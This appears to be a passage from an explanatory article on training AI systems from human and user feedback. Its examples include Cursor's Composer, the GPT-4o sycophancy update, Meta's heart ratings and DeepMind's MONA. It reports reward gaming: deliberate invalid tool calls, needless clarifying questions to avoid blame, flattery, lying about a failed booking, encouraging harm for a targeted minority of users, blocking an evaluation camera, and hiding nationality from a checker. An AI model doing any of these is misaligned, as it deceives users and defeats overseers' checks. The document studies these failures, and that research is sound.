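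Judging trainers by how well they agree with each other works only if the majority is right. Five people with the same misunderstanding will outvote two who know better, and the program may then learn to reverse the feedback from those two. A minority may also want something different, which an algorithm cannot represent if it treats all disagreement as error.

Each of the other methods also assumes that something is correct. REPaIR, Scherf et al., Abels et al., and Erskine et al. all use the task's reward, while CANDERE-COACH relies on its trusted labels. Kessler Faulkner et al. cite a 2017 result by Everitt et al. that an agent cannot recover from a corrupted reward signal without additional information. Without a reliable reward, trusted labels or a reliable majority, an agent cannot distinguish a trainer's consistent error from a consistent preference for another goal.

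### Dangers that the reward does not record

The most important warnings may be about things the reward leaves out. Suppose a cable lies across c2. The agent damages it every time it takes the short route but still gets +1 at the goal. One trainer has noticed and objects every time. If the method uses several trainers, the others have seen nothing wrong.

| Method | What happens to the warning |
|---|---|
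| REPaIR | The program reverses it once a run across c2 has reached the goal |
| Scherf and colleagues | The agent may take the advised detour at first, but stops listening as its confidence in its own policy grows |
| Erskine and colleagues | The program lowers its estimate of the trainer's accuracy, because both the reward and the other trainers point the other way |
| TriTrust-PBRL | The other trainers outvote it |
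| CANDERE-COACH | The warning survives if the trusted labels taught the classifier about the cable |

GAINS treats the warning differently because a takeover lowers the agent's reward directly. But each takeover subtracts only 1, while success adds 10. With the discount factor of 0.97 that Zhang and colleagues used, a detour to avoid one penalty at c2 is worthwhile only if it adds no more than three moves. If it adds four, the agent gets more reward by crossing the cable and taking the penalty, ignoring any time lost in the takeover.

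A trainer's accuracy on what the reward covers is weak evidence of how reliable their warnings are, because people can be right about one part of a task and wrong about another. The people in the sorting experiment knew how to pick up the objects but not where to put them. A trainer who is bad at finding the shortest route may also still be the only one who has seen the cable.

Trusted labels are more promising because people can collect them specifically for dangers that the reward omits. Labelers can examine a recording slowly instead of reacting in half a second, and they can ask someone with different experience to check it. This approach only works for dangers that somebody has thought of.

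For other dangers, a designer can let the program discard doubtful praise but require a person to review an objection before the program overrides it. A mistaken objection then wastes time and may leave the agent stuck until someone decides, but this usually does less harm than ignoring a correct objection.

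## User ratings and approvals in training language models

In most of the experiments so far, people knew they were training an agent. But someone who gives a chatbot a thumbs-up, or deletes a line of code that an assistant suggested, is usually just trying to finish a task. Companies now use such reactions to train language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants.

When user feedback trains a language model, the model's reply is the action and the conversation or code before it is the state. Each reaction is attached to a particular reply, so the algorithm doesn't have to infer which action it refers to, as it does when a robot's trainer presses a button late. But a robot has one or a few trainers, whereas a popular chatbot has millions of users who rarely rate anything, so the company can't easily learn how reliable each user is. Training also happens hours or months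 after the user has received the reply, so a bad rating can only improve what later users see.

### From clicks to rewards

The code editor Cursor has a model called Tab that suggests edits, which the user accepts with a keypress or ignores. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of its reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

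0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model gains by making a suggestion only when p is above 25 percent. Cursor trains Tab with a policy-gradient method, which needs reactions to the current version of the model. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28 percent higher acceptance rate. The code doesn't change until the user accepts, so a rejection is a veto as well as a score.

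In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) treat a developer's edits as corrective feedback. When their assistant proposes code, the program records the text just before and after it. Once the developer changes that surrounding text or moves to another file, the program takes the text now in between as the correct answer. Another language model trims this to the length of one suggestion, and the assistant is trained to produce it. Over five months, as the researchers refined this process, the acceptance rate among developers at Tencent Cloud rose from 25.7 to 35.7 percent. Dong and colleagues warn that the final code may be a quick fix the developer settled for. The assistant would then learn that fix, much as a robot trained to imitate human takeovers learns its operator's hesitation.

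Users of Meta's chatbot can put a heart on a reply, and they do so for about 0.1 percent of replies. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict the hearts, using replies without a heart as negative examples. This treated a missing heart as disapproval, even though users rarely give hearts. They then trained the chatbot to score well on this model and on two others, for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, hearts became 9.7 percent more common with a low weight on the heart model and 28 percent more common with a higher one.

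Helpfulness scores fell further as the weight on hearts rose, and safety scores fell in both versions. Users seldom put a heart on a refusal, so the heart model sometimes gave correct refusals low scores. Filtering the training data hardly helped. Users also often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and when hearts had too much weight, the chatbot kept closing with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

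Cursor also uses users' live reactions to train Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company could release a new version as often as every five hours. In live tests, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28 percent more often, and users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

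Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad scores. At first, the training program discarded any example in which the model had made an invalid call to a tool, such as a command to read a file. The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because these were never penalized. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. An RLIF agent that bumps into a wall forever benefits from the same gap in the reward. Cursor's engineers corrected the reward in both of Composer's cases. They argue that cheating is harder to get away with when live users judge the work than on a benchmark, because users want their work done, though this protection depends on users disliking the result.

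### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the old version on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why a model update increased sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and newer data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

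A small change in weight can be enough. Suppose an honest reply scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.2 on users' ratings, a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9, and the ratings have a weight of w. The flattering reply earns more if

0.6 + 0.9w > 1.0 + 0.2w

which is true when w is above about 0.57. Raising w from 0.5 to 0.6 would therefore reverse which reply the training favours.

OpenAI had tried the update on a small group of users before release. It judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that had gone into the training. If users prefer answers that agree with them, the training and the trial have the same bias, and more ratings won't reveal it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the users in the trial seemed to like it, a decision the company later called wrong. Its release process had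 no specific test for sycophancy.

The case is good evidence that user ratings failed as a check on the model, but weaker evidence that they caused its behaviour, because OpenAI had combined several changes in one update and described its explanation as an early assessment. A few days earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o and says GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds. The article also reports at least 13 lawsuits over alleged harm from GPT-4o.

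### Learning whom to flatter

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of user ratings in isolation. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked with users simulated by other language models, which gave a thumbs-up to especially good conversations and a thumbs-down to especially bad ones. The researchers then trained the model on those ratings.

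Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In political conversations, the model learned to agree with even the most extreme views. In another test, users asked it to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error they couldn't see. The model learned to say the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip. In therapy-like chats, it learned to encourage people who wanted to use drugs or commit violence.

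Many real people would object to such encouragement from a therapist, so the researchers repeated the therapy test with only a few of the users rewarding it. Even when only 2 percent of users did so, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and earlier messages. It encouraged them and treated nearly everyone else properly.

To see why, suppose that 98 percent of users give 1 for careful advice and 0 for encouragement, and the other 2 percent do the opposite:

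| What the model does | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone careful advice | 0.98 |
| Encourages everyone | 0.02 |
| Encourages only the 2 percent | 1.00 |

Targeting such users brings the model the most reward, but a company that watched the average would see only a slight improvement. Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language would not have revealed the problem either, because the model trained with 2 percent of such users scored about the same as the original.

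The researchers tried mixing examples of safe behaviour into the training data, up to 75 percent of the total. This did little to reduce the harm in therapy chats but improved the benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than it was. They also had another language model discard harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking test the model stopped lying and instead learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect. The filter resembles a blocker but acts on the training data rather than the model's replies.

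Williams and colleagues simulated the users and chose situations in which they expected trouble. The simulation is less of a weakness for the 2 percent result, which requires only that a few real people would reward harmful replies. The researchers also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real annotators about factual and coding questions.

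### Thanks for a failed attempt

The users in the booking test rated a result they couldn't see. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested how this affects a model that keeps learning from its users. A small language model attempted 30 tasks a day, and a simulated user reacted to each attempt. Every night, the model trained on the attempts a judge had accepted as successes.

In a simulated online shop, the model initially scored about 13 out of 100. It averaged 63 after two weeks with a judge that had access to the true outcome. When the model judged itself instead, its score reached 55 in the first week and then fell to 27.

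Kongsilp then trained a separate program to judge attempts from the user's reaction. With one version, two of five runs ended at 55 and 57, while the other three fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night. In each of those three, the program had misclassified one to three polite messages, such as "thanks for trying", as approval of a purchase the model never made. At least 96 percent of the training examples in these three runs were failed attempts.

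A later version first checked whether the user's reaction contained a clear verdict. After two weeks, four of five runs scored between 53 and 60, and the fifth had collapsed after learning from a single polite message. By day 60, the scores of the four successful runs had fallen to the level of self-judging, although their lessons were still mostly correct. Kongsilp links the decline to having too few lessons.

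The program did worse in a customer-service test where users could see the conversation but not the company's database. It interpreted the customers' reactions correctly, but 80 percent of the outcomes it accepted as successes were failures for which customers had thanked the agent. Better interpretation would not have caught these failures, because the customers lacked the information to recognize them.

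Across 97 two-week runs in the shop, final scores tended to be lower when failures made up a larger share of the lessons. The correlation was −0.81, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ranking. Kongsilp designed the shop's users, and the model was far smaller than those behind commercial chatbots, so larger models may decline less. Most of what the model learned or lost in the shop was a single skill, completing a purchase.

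### Approval without hindsight

A single reply is enough to flatter a user. Other ways of gaming feedback take preparation, such as an early step that makes a later judgement unreliable. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, present a Google DeepMind method that removes the benefit of such preparation. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". An ordinary agent chooses actions for the reward they bring now and later. A MONA agent maximises only

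r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

Here r_I is the immediate reward from the task, and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. The algorithm doesn't pass any later reward back to the action.

In one test of MONA, an agent on a grid earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. The run ends when a camera detects a box entering the hole. An ordinary agent learns to block the camera with one box so that it can push in both. Suppose the overseer gives 0.1 for a push towards the hole and nothing for blocking the camera. A MONA agent would then get 0.09 for the push and −0.01 for blocking the camera, because the second box's reward doesn't count towards the earlier move. This works even if the overseer doesn't recognise the trick, as long as they see no merit in blocking the camera.

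Like MONA, TAMER has a one-step horizon and relies on a person for foresight. Knox and Stone used this horizon to stop agents from going in circles to collect praise, while Farquhar and colleagues use it to stop agents from undermining their own evaluation. MONA keeps the task's immediate reward, which TAMER ignores. It also requires the overseer's approval to depend on how promising an action looks, not on how it turned out, whereas trainers in the Deep TAMER experiment waited to see how many pins fell before they gave a score.

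The other two tests used a language model. In one, the model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then code to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it wrote correct but trivial test cases, so its measured reward was high while its code did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower but the code was better.

In the other test, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. The ordinary agent learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The program that checked for mentions of nationality detected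 almost none of this. The MONA agent's decisions did not depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as was possible without using it.

The restriction on hindsight proved necessary. When the researchers based the approval on the loan decisions of a fixed copy of the model, the agent again learned to hide nationality in its summaries, even though it still looked only one step ahead.

MONA reduces performance when the overseer would not have approved the best plan. The standard example is "Move 37", which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Experts at first took it for a mistake, so an overseer would probably have scored it low. An overseer's poor foresight is also a problem. On the camera grid, adding noise to the approval made an agent look further ahead to solve the task, which brought it closer to the horizon at which blocking the camera becomes worthwhile.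 Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose cheating they expected people to detect and correct.

MONA also can't prevent cheating that takes one step. If an overseer likes flattery, a flattering reply earns approval immediately, so the method would not by itself have prevented the flattery in the GPT-4o update.

### Correcting an automated judge

Few people have time to check every task that a computer-use agent, a model that operates a computer by clicking and typing, attempts in training. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, use another model as the judge. It sees the instruction and the final screenshot and answers yes or no. Let m be the share of real successes that it calls failures, and f the share of real failures that it calls successes. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the corrected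 reward is

(answer − f) / (1 − m − f)

If the judge rejects 30% of real successes (m = 0.3) and approves 10% of real failures (f = 0.1), the formula gives a reward of 1.5 for a yes and −0.17 for a no. The average reward is then 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.17, or about 1, for a real success and 0 for a real failure. The formula works only if m + f is below 1, so the judge has to be better than guessing.

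To estimate m and f, the researchers set aside 20 tasks for each of 42 applications on each operating system and compared the judge's answers with correct labels. They then trained a separate agent for each system on other tasks. These are the success rates on three standard benchmarks:

| Training | macOS | Windows | Linux |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 33.1% | 28.3% |
| Judge's raw answers | 14.9% | 35.7% | 41.8% |
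| Corrected rewards | 20.3% | 44.2% | 43.2% |

The correction added 5.1 percentage points on average, but the formula alone doesn't explain the gain. For any one agent, it multiplies every reward by the same number and shifts it by the same amount. If all runs have the same length, this can't change which behaviour earns the most. Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge that such rescaling makes no difference to policy-gradient methods on average, though it can affect how well training works in practice. Part of the gain may also be chance, since they report only one success rate for each setting.

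The correction also assumes that m and f stay fixed. Suppose the judge always mistakes one kind of final screen for success. An agent that learns to produce that screen earns 1.5 every time without completing the task, however accurate the judge is on other screens.

Accuracy can also fall as the agent changes. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), a predictor scored a model's proposals during training, and the researchers carried out some of the proposals to check the scores. After 16 training steps, 18 percent of the proposals that the predictor had rated above their group's average were below it, and after 128 steps, 55 percent were. When the researchers updated the predictor during training, the error rate stayed between 30 and 36 percent at the steps they compared. An error rate measured only before training can therefore become badly out of date.

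### Which lessons carry over

The lessons from designing rewards for robots apply to language models with little change. Researchers who had seen an agent hover beside its goal to collect praise could have predicted that a coding model would ask questions to avoid blame. Language models, like robots, also need a reference outside the feedback to check it against. The shop experiment used true outcomes, and OpenAI could have used its expert testers' judgments.

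Adding trainers helps less with language models than with robots. More trainers reduce random error, but training still moves a language model towards the replies people overrate. Estimating each user's accuracy doesn't solve this either, because that accuracy depends partly on what the model tells them.

User ratings also mostly lack the protection that a live trainer provides, because a thumbs-down can't undo a reply the user has already received. Code suggestions are an exception, because they take effect only when the user accepts them. Cursor expects future agents to work in the background for hours before the user looks at the result. If such an agent can delete files or send messages before then, rejecting the result can't prevent those actions.
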